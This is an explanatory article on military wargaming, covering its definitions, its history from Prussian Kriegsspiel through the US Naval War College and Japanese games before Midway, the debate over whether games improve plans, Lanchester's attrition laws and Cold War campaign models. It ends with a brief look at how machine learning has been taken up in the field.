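# Wargaming and the slow adoption of modelling, simulation and AI in defence planning

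## What is a wargame, and how does it differ from a model or a simulation?

A wargame is a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, without moving real forces. The players usually divide into blue, their own side, and red, the adversary, and each side decides what its forces do on a map or a screen. Armed forces have tested plans this way since the Prussian army took up Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") in the 1820s, and many games still rely on maps, discussion and expert judgement. Defence ministries have repeatedly said they will modernise the method with computer simulation and machine learning, but they have done so more slowly than they said they would. Specialists disagree about whether that is a failure or, in part, good sense. Some of the disagreement is about what "wargame" means. The definition that US and NATO planners now use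 requires human players, whereas a computer can run a simulation alone.

### Wargames, models, simulations and exercises

Joint Publication 5-0, the US doctrine for planning operations that involve more than one service, defines wargames as depictions of a conflict or rivalry in an artificial setting, "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, used the same definition in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), its report on wargaming at the US Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War since September 2025).

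Older definitions of a wargame did not mention the players. In 2006 the official US definition was "a simulation, by whatever means, of a military operation" with two or more opposing forces, according to the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. NATO's definition was much the same in 2017. The UK Ministry of Defence declined to adopt it in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) because it did not mention the players' decisions. The newest official text, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), describes people making the decisions in a "safe-to-fail environment", where mistakes kill no one.

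A model is a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process. A simulation is a model run forward through time. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, gives the example of an aircraft wing. A scaled-down wing is a model, and testing it in a wind tunnel to measure what happens as the wind speed changes is a simulation. Caffrey says a modern wargame also needs opponents who compete inside the simulation. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* likewise says that we learn very little about soccer from a very good model of how a ball moves.

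All wargames contain some simulation, even if it is only a printed table and a die. The UK Ministry of Defence compares the simulation to an engine that works out results, and warns readers not to mistake the engine for the game. Military users sort simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment; in a virtual one, real people use simulated equipment, such as a cockpit simulator; and in a constructive one, both are simulated. Wargames mostly use constructive simulations, which may represent individual tanks and aircraft or whole formations. Analysts use campaign models, which are computer simulations of a whole theatre of war, to compare forces and budgets. The Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a US military combat simulation framework, lets analysts build aircraft, sensors and weapons in software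 and run them against each other. Before anyone relies on such a tool, officials expect validation (a check that it is close enough to reality for the intended use) and accreditation (formal approval for that use).

A live exercise moves actual troops, ships or aircraft. Writers differ on whether it counts as a wargame. Caffrey says it does if it has a thinking opponent, which includes Red Flag, a US Air Force exercise with its own aggressor force, but not a drill in moving units. GAO treats exercises and wargames as separate, and most current writing on defence planning is easier to follow with that distinction.

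The other border, between wargames and simulations, matters more for machine learning. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a practitioners' guide but not an official NATO publication, excludes from wargaming any event in which an automated system makes the decisions, and calls this "computer or simulation-assisted analysis". Software that fights thousands of simulated battles is part of a wargame only when human players make the choices that drive it. A program that plays both blue and red, however well, is therefore running a simulation. This is a convention, and the line could be drawn elsewhere, but it distinguishes simulations, which give analysts a spread of outcomes, from wargames, which give them a record of what people chose and why.

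### One analytic game from question to report

People run analytic wargames to inform a plan, concept or purchase, rather than to teach the players. Most games do some of both, though in 1966 Francis McHugh advised designers at the US Naval War College to aim for one or the other.

In an invented example, a general plans for one brigade to seize a river crossing and, the next day, the town behind it. The general's headquarters is the sponsor, which requests and pays for the wargame. The headquarters goes to a provider, which designs, runs and analyses the game. The provider might be a war college, a staff cell, a research centre or a contractor.

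The sponsor wants to know whether the plan will work. A good provider steers the discussion towards a question a game can answer, such as what red could do between the river and the town to stop the brigade. NATO Allied Command Transformation tells designers to agree on the problem with the sponsor before going any further, and to limit the game to three or four objectives.

The designer then picks the map, the forces, the length of a turn, the rules for combat and how much each side knows about the other. Planning for the data starts earlier, in the first talks with the sponsor, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Phases of a Wargame*. The team playtests every component before the real players arrive.

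Blue and red sit in separate rooms. Blue sends its three battalions against the single red battalion at the crossing. Red's commander expected this and has ordered the bridge blown at the first sight of blue troops. An adjudicator now decides what happens, a step called adjudication, and tells each side only what it would know in the field. The next turn starts from the new position. When a headquarters tests a plan under NATO doctrine, each cycle consists of action, reaction and counter-action, with the friendly side moving first. The staff then assess the result before starting the next cycle.

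Analysts meanwhile record every move and the players' stated reasons for it. This is tiring work, and NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests at least one or two analysts for each team. Afterwards the provider studies the record and sends the sponsor a report. Here the main finding might be that the plan depended on one bridge and that blue had no bridging equipment within a day's drive. GAO found that sponsors use the results at their own discretion. The sponsor may change the plan, ask for a simulation of the crossing, order an exercise, or do nothing.

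### Umpire, table or computer

Suppose the designer has given the adjudicator a table in which an attacker at three-to-one odds wins on a die roll of 3, 4, 5 or 6, a probability of 2/3. The attack on the town needs the same roll. The chance that both attacks succeed is then 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, so a plan that needs both will probably fail even though each attack will probably succeed.

That figure assumes the brigade is as strong on the second day as on the first. If losses at the river cut the odds to two to one, and the table's required roll is then 4 or better, the chance of taking both objectives drops to 0.33.

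An umpire might overrule the die. Suppose blue rolls a 5, which wins the crossing according to the table, but the table is based on the number of battalions and leaves out bridges. The umpire, who knows red's orders, rules that blue's infantry hold the far bank without their tanks and that the attack on the town must wait a day. If blue instead rolls a 2 on the first morning, the attack fails according to the table, the town never comes into play, and thirty officers who have set aside three days have nothing left to do. The umpire may let the crossing succeed with heavy losses, so that the sponsor learns something about the second half of the plan, and have the analysts record that the umpire decided the result.

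The UK Ministry of Defence calls it moderation when an adjudicator steers results away from extremes, and warns that the habit can hide how exposed a plan is to chance and bad luck. In the river crossing, an umpire who always gives the likelier result will pass the first attack and then the second every time, and the sponsor will hear that the plan works even though its chance of success is 0.44.

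A computer could simulate the two attacks ten thousand times and return a success rate of about 44 per cent. It could repeat the calculation for other odds, or for a brigade that loses a fifth of its strength at the river. But no run would include blowing up the bridge unless a programmer had allowed for it. A computer can also adjudicate for human players, calculating the losses that follow from their decisions, but somebody still has to check that the software is working properly.

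Practitioners call adjudication free when umpires rule on their own judgement, and rigid when fixed rules and data decide the result, whether a person or a machine applies them. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may overrule them, as at the bridge. In some games, the players decide the result by argument. In a briefing on how to test a strategic communications plan, Odum (2025) describes a game of this kind in which players debate each action and then settle it with a die roll and a probability chart.

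Each of these methods is prone to its own kind of error. Free adjudication depends on the umpire's authority, and Caffrey describes how it suffered in the German army once players outranked the umpires and preferred their own opinion. Tables become outdated, and NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions against using figures from industrial-age warfare to adjudicate a future digital battle. Sometimes the data never existed. Rear Admiral Ernest King remarked in 1935 that the US Navy's game rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, since naval aviation had not yet fought a war. Software would have applied those rules faster without making them more accurate. A computer also makes it harder for players to see why they lost, and players who distrust a result tend to argue with it or ignore it.

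### Where games enter defence planning

The UK Ministry of Defence estimates that wargames are most often used to test courses of action, the alternative ways of carrying out a mission that a staff compares before the commander chooses one. The river plan is one course of action, and going round by the north would be another. Under NATO doctrine, the staff use the wargame to correct the plan, estimate casualties, list the extra forces needed, and identify the points at which the commander will have to make a decision.

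Games also help shape concepts, meaning ideas about how a force should fight in future. In 2022 GAO's auditors watched the second of three games on how the US Army might operate after 2035. They also attended a Navy game on supplying a scattered fleet under attack, with more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. The Navy concluded from it that the most useful investments gave commanders flexibility, and that many of these were fairly cheap.

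Force design, the choice of what units and equipment a service should have, is the use of wargaming in which the most money depends on the results. The US Marine Corps ran twenty major wargames in the first two years of the reorganisation that became Force Design 2030. In *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) propose a fixed order for such games, to establish in turn whether there is a new problem, whether a concept exists to deal with it, where the present force falls short, what new capabilities would have to do, and which systems might do it. They complain that neither the Marine Corps nor the Pentagon has ever codified such a process. Although they run wargames for a living, they call them "an insufficient basis alone to design an entire force".

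Pentagon officials similarly told GAO that no single game should justify a major decision, and that games do not predict, so they cannot be used to determine which weapons to buy or how many. The river crossing shows one reason not to rely on a single game. A general who watches one play and sees both attacks succeed has learned little about the odds, because the plan comes out that way 44 times in 100. Even three plays in a row would all succeed about 9 times in 100. The players' effect on the result is harder to account for than the die's. With different people in the red room, the bridge may still be standing, and nobody has a probability for that.

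A 2021 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which GAO quotes alongside the officials' warnings, makes the stronger claim that wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The two positions can be compatible, since the instruction concerns the combined results of many games and experiments. In practice the distinction is slight. Ambler and colleagues write that reasoning from wargames informs a good deal of spending on people and equipment.

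Some dispute the view that games have no predictive value. The UK Ministry of Defence cites work by K. C. Green (2005) as some evidence that role play forecasts decisions in conflicts better than a lone expert or game theory does. It also cites Gulf Strike, a commercial board game. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff rang the game's designer, Mark Herman, at ten in the morning, and he had an adapted version in play by three that afternoon. When planners later played it with real data on forces, the war lasted two turns, with almost no American losses. This result put Herman at odds with the Army's own analysts, and he proved to be right. But one success, picked out afterwards, does not show how often such games are wrong.

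### Machine learning and the levels of uptake

Reinforcement learning is one of the two kinds of AI that come up most often in proposals to modernise wargaming. It trains a program by letting it act many times and rewarding good outcomes. For war, the program has to act inside a simulation, so it can learn only what the simulation contains.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that reads and writes ordinary language. It can play a side, advise a player or adjudicate, and it can take part in games that consist mostly of talk.

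When an official or a company says that a military "uses AI" in its wargames, the phrase may cover anything from a speech to a daily habit. Five levels of uptake keep these apart:

1. Announced: a ministry, service or company has said that it will use the technique.
2. Funded: someone has signed a contract or set aside a budget for it.
3. Tried in an experiment: people have run it in a laboratory or a trial game, and no decision hung on the result.
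4. Used in a game that informs decisions: a sponsor with a real plan, concept or purchase to settle has received results that the tool helped to produce.
5. Routine: staff use it in game after game as a matter of course, without a special project to keep it going.

A tool need not go through these stages in order. An officer can try a language model on a laptop long before anyone announces or pays for anything, and a ministry can fund a system for years that no sponsor ever uses.

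## How did a Prussian officers' game become a way of planning wars?

The Prussian game developed from chess. In 1780 Johann Christian Ludwig Helwig, master of the pages at the Duke of Brunswick's court, built a board of 1,666 squares, coloured to represent mountains, marshes, forests, lakes and villages. He wanted young noblemen to think about military questions. Armies in France, Austria and Italy soon adopted the game. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) traces it through several more versions. Georg Venturini, a military theorist from Schleswig, published a far more elaborate one in 1797 and kept revising it. The board grew to 3,600 squares, each representing a square mile of real terrain between France and Belgium, and the sixty pages of rules covered supply and the difficulty of moving in winter.

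In 1811 Baron Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian official at Breslau, devised a war game in which, unlike in chess, players could not see everything and an attack could fail. He modelled the ground on a table at a scale of 1:2,373 and used wooden blocks for troops. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks and told each side only what it would know at that point in a real battle. The umpire looked up the likely losses in tables that allowed for range and terrain and then, by Caffrey's account, rolled dice to fix the exact number, so the same attack could have different results.

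Prussia at first used the invention to educate princes. Reisswitz's son, an army lieutenant, adapted it for regiments to use. His 1824 version replaced the terrain model with a 1:8,000 map that officers could roll up and carry, and coloured the two sides red and blue. The umpires began by outlining where the armies stood and why they were fighting. Each commander then wrote a plan, with orders for every unit and the position the troops should end up in. One umpire moved the troops while another worked out the result of each attack and recorded the losses. The rules covered nearly everything a force up to the size of a corps might do.

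General Karl von Müffling, chief of the Prussian general staff, expected a demonstration of the game to bore him, but by the end he exclaimed, "It's not a game at all! It's training for war." The king ordered every regiment to play regularly, and by the end of the 1820s the regiments were buying sets with state money. Many officers disliked the order. The game took hours, and Caffrey writes that the younger Reisswitz's comrades resented this so much that the lieutenant became isolated and committed suicide in 1827. Vego adds that the officers who directed play often did not understand the game and ran it mechanically.

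Müffling's remark also shows an early unease with the word "game" that has persisted. Caffrey found that armed forces have hidden their wargames under names such as "map maneuver", "chart maneuver" and, more recently, "modeling and simulation", which makes the history hard to research.

### Rules against judgement

Until the 1870s most Prussian officers found the game slow and tiresome. Beginners struggled with the tables. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that many of those who mastered them used the rules to win and stopped thinking about tactics.

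Under the early rules, units fought to the last man, which real units do not do. In 1877 a Saxon captain named Naumann published rules that set the level of losses at which a unit stops functioning. A few years later Major W. R. Livermore of the US Army checked the German casualty tables against figures from the American Civil War and from Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71. He found that the losses in the tables were usually too low, and raised them. General William T. Sherman, who then headed the US Army, nevertheless refused to adopt the game, objecting that it treated soldiers as blocks of wood when real ones feel fear and respond to leadership.

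In 1875 the Prussian officer Klemens Meckel argued that the director should be free to set aside some of the rules, though not those for the effect of fire. The next year another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping all the written rules and letting the umpire decide from experience. He was following the example of Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who settled outcomes in exercises by judgement and without dice. An officer who had been under fire in 1870 could rule in a moment on an attack that would have taken many minutes to calculate under the written rules. Games became faster, and officers played them more often.

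Free umpiring depended on combat experience, which the army could not renew in peacetime. The veterans of 1870–71 retired and died, and their successors had never seen a battle, so players had less reason to accept their rulings. Umpires also tended to give way to players who outranked them. Kaiser Wilhelm II was the extreme case. According to Caffrey, he would open a staff exercise by announcing the perfect plan, after which every officer wanted to be on his team, and his team always won. A casualty table would have given the same losses for the same attack, whatever the player's rank. Going back to the tables would have removed the deference, but it would not have made the losses accurate, because the tables had been wrong about casualties for decades before Livermore compared them with real wars.

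### The general staff's games

Moltke led the general staff from 1857 to 1888 and had belonged to a wargaming club as a young lieutenant. When he became chief, he ordered more games and met resistance, which he overcame through the promotion system. Ambitious officers wanted to join the staff corps, which only admitted graduates of the War College. Moltke required every applicant to the college to send a letter from his commander assessing how the applicant had performed as the senior umpire of a wargame.

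Moltke took students at the college on what he called staff rides, and Caffrey describes how one of these produced a war plan. At a real invasion route into Prussia, Moltke described the likely first clash. Each officer proposed a plan, starting with the most junior, so that nobody had to contradict a superior. Once the group had agreed, they played the plan on a map. The most senior general present after Moltke commanded the invaders, the next most senior commanded the Prussians, and the others divided equally between them. The next day the local garrison marched a few hundred men along the roads that thousands would use, to check the timings. The result was filed as the actual war plan for that route.

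Prussia's victories persuaded other countries to copy its methods. Prince Kraft zu Hohenlohe-Ingelfingen, a Prussian general, wrote that the officers' quick decisions in 1870–71 were "in no small measure due to the war games". That is a participant's opinion, and the same officers had also been through staff training and exercises, and many had fought in an earlier war.

Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff from 1891 to 1906, led 31 staff rides of ten to fourteen days each. Writers on wargaming have often treated them as rehearsals for the invasion of France in 1914. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* reviews two decades of argument among historians and concludes that most of the rides were training. The scenario of one ride in late 1905 put seven-eighths of the German army in the east, which does not match the deployment plan the staff drafted that year. The army also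 gave the records a lower secrecy grading than real plans.

Schlieffen did test a real plan in 1905, in a separate series of games for the most senior staff officers. He commanded the German right wing as it swept through Belgium and crossed the Seine west of Paris. The staff drew up four ways for the French to strike back, played three of them, then revised the French plans and played again. The historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen left out the French reply he thought most dangerous. The games also rested on the assumption that Germany would fight France alone. In 1914 Schlieffen's successor, Moltke's nephew, sent the army through Belgium while Germany was also at war with Russia, so the failure of that campaign is poor evidence of whether the 1905 games were any good.

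### Other armies and navies

Caffrey found that wargaming spread in much the same way in each country. A young officer translated a German manual, often improving it, and met opposition before the institution eventually adopted it. In naval wargaming, Germany also borrowed from Britain. Ewin's *Royal Navy wargames 1900-1915* records that the German navy began official games in 1876 and the Russian navy in the early 1880s, both drawing on hobby games published by British officers. The Royal Navy's own war college started around 1900.

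Naval staffs soon noticed things a game could not represent. A British intelligence report of 1903 said that players felt bound to do something in the few days available, so a game had none of the long waiting of a real naval war. It also said that no one had yet learned anything from a game about how to protect merchant shipping, which became one of Britain's most urgent problems in the First World War.

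Good games did not always change anything. Russian naval officers played a war with Japan three times between 1895 and 1903 and concluded that it would be very hard and should be avoided. They failed to persuade the Tsar, and Russia lost the war of 1904–05. In 1915, officers in a game in the British battlecruiser fleet showed a lack of initiative. An able staff officer recorded this, but the fleet suffered from the same fault at Jutland the following year.

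In 1911 Grand Duke Nicholas Nikolaevich asked the Tsar to cancel a large Russian army game because he did not want generals subjected to "examinations". The Russian general staff did hold a game at Kiev in April 1914, but mainly to convince doubtful commanders that the existing plan was correct. In the game, the Russian First Army came close to defeat near East Prussia. It recovered only after the Germans moved three corps away in response to British troops arriving in France. The Russian side won, and the directors took this as proof that the plan was correct.

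The British army drew the wrong lesson from a game run with a more open mind. In 1905 Major General James Grierson organised the game to see whether a British force could reach Belgium in time to resist a German invasion. The scenario assumed that Germany would enter Belgium only after several months of war, with about seven corps. British strategists came to believe this assumption, although the game had not tested it, and Halstead cites the judgement that the belief took "some years to eradicate". The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook still credits the game with anticipating the Schlieffen plan, although Grierson's staff had set the invasion of Belgium as a condition of the game.

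### Newport and the plan for war with Japan

William McCarty Little, a retired naval officer who had studied the Prussian method, brought wargaming to the US Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, where he worked for years with no pay beyond his pension. In 1887 he lectured on the subject and helped run the first joint Army–Navy wargaming exercise, but the Army's high command promptly forbade any more joint exercises.

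Between the world wars the college played more than 300 games. Wong reports in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* that about half dealt with the strategy of a whole theatre, and that all but nine of those imagined a war with Japan. The United States was Blue and Japan was Orange. Students wrote plans, moved model ships across large charts, and looked up the results of gunfire and torpedoes in tables. A tactical move represented three minutes of battle, and its gunfire could take 45 calculations to work out. Some directors had the two sides swap places and carry out each other's plans.

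Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually followed the Navy's current plan for a war with Japan. Until 1933, that plan was for the fleet to steam straight to the Philippines and relieve the army at Manila. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that gaming made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the Navy's later success, and the change in that plan is the best evidence for this.

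In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution webinar about the Newport games, Friedman describes the Big Game of 1933. Blue won, as usual, because it had more ships. Captain Van Auken, whom the college had assigned to evaluate the play, looked at the state of the winning fleet. Most of the American battleships had underwater damage and would stay afloat only as long as their pumps ran. The anchorages in the southern Philippines had no floating dry docks, while the Japanese ships could go home for repairs. Manila had also fallen before the fleet could reach it. The Chief of Naval Operations read Van Auken's account and replaced the dash to Manila with a step-by-step advance, which is how the Navy fought the Pacific war.

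The idea predated 1933. As a student at Newport ten years earlier, Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, had written that a war with Japan would require "a series of bases westward of Oahu". The game added a specific case, in which a fleet won a battle but was then unable to fight on. Even this lesson depended on one officer's comments, because the score alone would have supported the old plan.

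The Navy also asked the college how it should use aircraft carriers, and the college's president answered with counts from recent games. Friedman says these answers shaped the next class of carriers. The fleet tested ideas from the games in exercises at sea and sent the results back to Newport. Wong credits this exchange with the practice of massing aircraft for a strike. Because both sides in the games had aircraft, officers who did not fly learned what aircraft could do. One of these officers was Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who commanded a carrier task force at Midway. By contrast, Friedman noted in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the Royal Navy's college gave its students one lecture on naval aviation and one game at the end of the course.

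Some of the games' data and rules were wrong. William Sims, the admiral who built up gaming at Newport after the First World War, used game data to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States. According to Friedman, Sims had overestimated the power of British guns, and the American fleet did better with the correct figures. The damage rules also left out lucky hits, so no ship in a game could blow up as HMS Hood did in 1941.

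Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, compared the college's 1936 rules with what happened in the Pacific. The most serious omission was Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which could travel about 20,000 metres, as far as a cruiser's guns could fire. The US Navy did not understand this until 1943 and had blamed submarines for some of the hits on its cruisers. Curry regards the omission as a failure of intelligence rather than game design, because the designers could not write rules for a weapon they did not know about.

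The torpedo is also hard to reconcile with the best-known tribute to the Newport games, a remark attributed to Nimitz that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. Curry gives the source as a speech of 1950. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's wargaming department, says the familiar wording developed in letters between Nimitz and the college in 1962. Logel prefers a speech Nimitz gave at Newport on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, in which he praised the college for having "strengthened and regularized" its graduates' reasoning.

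The choice of quotation reflects a disagreement about how the games worked. Logel, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, argues that they succeeded by forming "habits of mind" rather than by predicting events. Friedman gives more weight to the college's research, which changed war plans and ship designs. Both effects could be real, but research needs more accurate rules than teaching does. A student can learn to think about a clever enemy from a game with the wrong torpedo ranges, but those ranges would mislead someone designing a cruiser.

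The college's research role faded soon after its greatest success. The Navy moved the college into its education system and stopped asking for its views on new warships. Friedman looked for the reason but could not find it.

### Japan's games before Midway

Japanese naval officers learned wargaming in the same period and used it heavily. In autumn 1941 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, had his staff play out the attack on Pearl Harbor to see whether it was feasible and could achieve surprise, and which route the carriers should take. The attack succeeded, but one participant in the games, Hansaku Yoshioka, later complained that they had inflated Japanese strength and underrated the Americans, and that the umpires had favoured Japan.

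Before trying to seize Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy tested its plans in wargames. The umpires ruled that land-based American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the games, overruled them, cutting the loss to one carrier and letting the other take part in the next stage, the invasions of New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle that June, Japan lost four carriers. Teachers of wargaming have told the story ever since as a warning against commanders who change results they dislike.

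Peter Perla, author of *The Art of Wargaming*, thought this missed the point. He agreed that the games were "almost certainly biased" but defended the ruling. American B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carriers several times without scoring a hit, so reducing the damage from such an attack was reasonable. The games had also raised the possibility of an ambush from the north, and Ugaki had repeated the warning. Perla thought the real failure was that the planners ignored it.

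Minoru Genda, who helped plan the Pearl Harbor attack, blamed Captain Chiaki Matsuda, who played the American side. Matsuda did not send the American fleet out for a decisive battle, and Genda told interrogators after the war that this may have misled the Japanese about American thinking. Friedman criticizes the Japanese approach more broadly, saying that they played through their own operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong, whereas at Newport either side could wreck the other's plan.

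A more honest umpire would not have saved the carriers if Perla is right that the game produced the useful warning and nobody acted on it. If Genda is right, the game needed a better player on the enemy side. The German army had such a player in Lieutenant Colonel Ulrich Liss, a specialist on Western armies. In its games before the invasion of France in 1940, he played the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, and reacted slowly to an attack through the Ardennes. The result helped persuade General Franz Halder, the chief of staff, to make that the main attack, and the real Allied armies were similarly slow to react.

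### Do wargames improve plans?

Most of the case for wargames rests on stories like that one, but such stories would exist even if games were useless. Suppose half of a hundred plans would succeed in war, and a staff's games approved or rejected them no better than a coin toss. About 25 plans would pass the game and then succeed in war, and about 25 would fail in both. An enthusiast could cite those fifty as evidence and leave out the rest. In practice, stories can also understate the value of games, because when a game leads a general to drop a bad plan, no battle follows to show that the plan would have failed.

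Hindsight affects how people judge wargames. Participants complained of bias in the Japanese games before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, but only the Midway games became a cautionary tale, because only that operation failed. The outcome of a war does not prove that the games played before it were good or worthless. Prussia won wars after Moltke's games, and Germany and Japan lost the Second World War after gaming extensively.

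The evidence from the Pacific is stronger than most because surviving documents link a game in 1933 to a comment, the comment to a decision, and the decision to a campaign. But they do not show what the Navy would have done without the game. A fair test would compare navies that played such games with similar navies that did not. The contrast with the Royal Navy is a start, but the two services differed in many other ways. Friedman tried to compare American gaming with that of other countries and admits that the comparison "didn't work terribly well".

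Curry looked for mistakes in declassified professional wargames and found them in every period. British rules of 1896 stated that a frontal attack on artillery would be costly but "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. In rule sets from 1976 to 1984, the figures for what looked like the same tank engagement ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, and for the same guided missile from 26 to 83 per cent, so they cannot all be right. Curry did not examine whether such errors changed what players learned, and still calls the games invaluable for training people to make decisions. Much of the paper's support for this comes from official handbooks and wargame designers, so it is weaker than the evidence of error.

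The most recent well-known case, Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, is harder to interpret than either the critics or the defenders of its wargames have suggested. Halstead cites a December 2023 *Washington Post* report that US officers had run eight major tabletop wargames to test plans for the offensive. It fell far short of its aims, and Ukrainian officials dismissed the games, saying "it doesn't work like that now" in a war of trenches and constant drones. Some in the wargaming community replied that Ukraine had not adopted the plan the games produced.

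If so, the summer's fighting did not test that plan, so its failure is not evidence against the games, though the plan might still have failed. The Ukrainian complaint could still be correct, since a casualty table that leaves out cheap drones will understate the losses of any force that masses its vehicles in the open. Checking this would require comparing the umpires' assumptions about drones with the attacking brigades' actual losses.

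## What did computers change after 1945, and what became of the first automated players?

During the Second World War, British and American scientists regularly compared the assumptions behind military plans with actual results. Their work became known as operations research, the use of statistics and mathematics to improve military operations. Caffrey writes that it began with the Battle of the Atlantic, where analysts looked for the best use of scarce Allied resources. By the end of the war, the armed services were bringing these analysts every type of problem.

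These analysts studied weapons already in use, so each convoy and patrol added to their data. After the war the services wanted to know which weapons to buy next. Nobody has combat statistics for a weapon that does not yet exist, as GAO noted in *Models, Data, And War* (1980), its report to Congress criticising defence analysis. Analysts simulated combat to produce the missing data.

The US Air Force helped set up the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, partly to keep its access to these specialists. In 1948 RAND began experimenting with games about international crises, and by 1954 it was building a computer model of the whole Cold War competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Air War College and the State Department suggested adding politics and economics, but the model handled these crudely. RAND later went back to relying on umpires' judgement. The Naval War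 College opened a computerised game in 1958. According to Caffrey, writers later admitted in articles that it never quite worked, apart from its large status screen, but having a computer made an old-fashioned method look modern.

Manual games continued alongside computers. The British Army developed games for studying a division in battle, and the Canadian Army based its own on them in the 1950s. But the money went increasingly to computing. A 1971 survey counted more than 450 active models, simulations and games in the Pentagon, and by 1980 the Pentagon was spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies.

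### Lanchester's square law

A combat simulation needs a rule for how fast each side loses people and equipment. The best-known rule comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it in 1914. It states that each side's loss rate is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If red has R shooters and blue has B, then

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

where r and b are the rates at which one red or one blue shooter puts enemies out of action. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and adding up the losses from the start of the fight gives

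R₀² − R² = E(B₀² − B²)

where R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers and E is b/r, the effectiveness of one blue shooter relative to one red shooter. Analysts call this the square law because numbers enter it squared while effectiveness does not.

If 100 red tanks fight 50 blue tanks of equal quality until blue has none left, the number of surviving red tanks, R, is given by R² = 100² − 50² = 7,500. About 87 red tanks survive, so red loses about 13 tanks while destroying 50. If each blue tank is twice as effective, R² = 100² − 2 × 50² = 5,000, and about 71 red tanks survive. Blue's tanks would have to be four times as effective to fight red to a draw.

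Numbers matter so much because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to divide its fire between. For the same reason, it helps to fight an enemy one part at a time. If red and blue each had 100 tanks and met all at once, they would destroy each other, but if red meets blue's tanks in two separate groups of 50, it has 87 left after the first fight and 71 after the second.

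The square law assumes aimed fire, in which shooters can see when they have destroyed a target and move on to the next. If they fire into an area without knowing what they have hit, Lanchester's linear law applies, and effectiveness counts for as much as numbers. The two laws give very different results when 100 red tanks fight 50 blue tanks to the finish:

| Effectiveness of a blue tank relative to a red one | Survivors, square law | Survivors, linear law |
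|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87 red | 50 red |
| Twice | 71 red | None |
| Four times | None | 25 blue |

The choice of law therefore matters to anyone deciding between a few good tanks and many cheap ones. In GAO's example, 20 NATO tanks fought 60 from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. To break even, the NATO tanks had to be three times as effective under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. The Pentagon's models did not apply the laws consistently. The Army's model calculated aircraft losses to surface-to-air missiles with a linear equation, while a model used by the Secretary of Defense's office approximated the square law. GAO said it did not know which was correct, because nobody had done the systematic field experiments that might settle the question.

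The original equations give each side a single type of weapon and leave out terrain, tactics, supply and reinforcement. They also leave out chance, so the same starting numbers always produce the same number of survivors. Soldiers never retreat or panic, which was also General Sherman's complaint about the Prussian rules. Later versions add many of these factors, but some are hard to express as a rate of killing. GAO gives the example of a machine gun, which may cause few casualties because infantry drop to the ground when it opens fire. Artillery and mortars then kill them there. An equation that counts only the kills each weapon makes itself will undervalue the machine gun.

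Supporters of Lanchester's law often cite the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that Lanchester's equations could closely reproduce the number of American troops still fighting each day. But Engel estimated each side's effectiveness from the same battle, so the match does not show that anyone could have predicted the losses.

### Inside the campaign models

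A campaign model applies rules like these to a whole theatre of war. GAO examined four such models in 1980. Each divided the front in Central Europe into sectors, calculated losses and the movement of the front line over a short period, and used the result as the starting point for the next period. The shortest period was 30 seconds in one model and a day in two others.

Three of the models combined different weapons into scores for combat power. This kept the models manageable but left out information the planners needed. If a force of light, medium and heavy tanks loses half its score, planners cannot tell which tanks are left or which need replacing. The fourth model, VECTOR, tracked each type of weapon separately. It required about 212,000 items of data for a run, compared with 40,000 for IDAGAM, the model used by the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

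IDAGAM based its loss rates on past battles. In an attack on prepared defences at three-to-one odds, the attacker lost 1.3 per cent of its people a day and the defender 2.1 per cent. These figures came from only 37 engagements in the Second World War and Korea, of which fifteen were fought on Okinawa and two in France. The Pentagon was using the results to study a war in Germany against an enemy with guided missiles.

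The Army's model, CEM, helped determine ammunition stocks and the size of the army. The losses it calculated depended heavily on an adjustment called the k-factor. Analysts set the k-factor to whatever value would reproduce the result of a wargame, a field experiment or a more detailed model. Small changes in it could reverse the policy conclusion, and GAO found no record of the values used or the scenarios they came from. An official who trusted CEM because it had no players might have been relying on the opinions of unknown players in an earlier wargame.

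A result that was sound for a small fight could mislead analysts about a larger one. GAO describes a comparison of two armoured vehicles that fired anti-tank missiles. The one with a telescoping mount could hide better and won when fighting alone. In a larger battle, the mount jammed in the raised position. The enemy saw the exposed vehicles as a serious threat and split its fire, which helped the tanks alongside them and made the whole force more effective.

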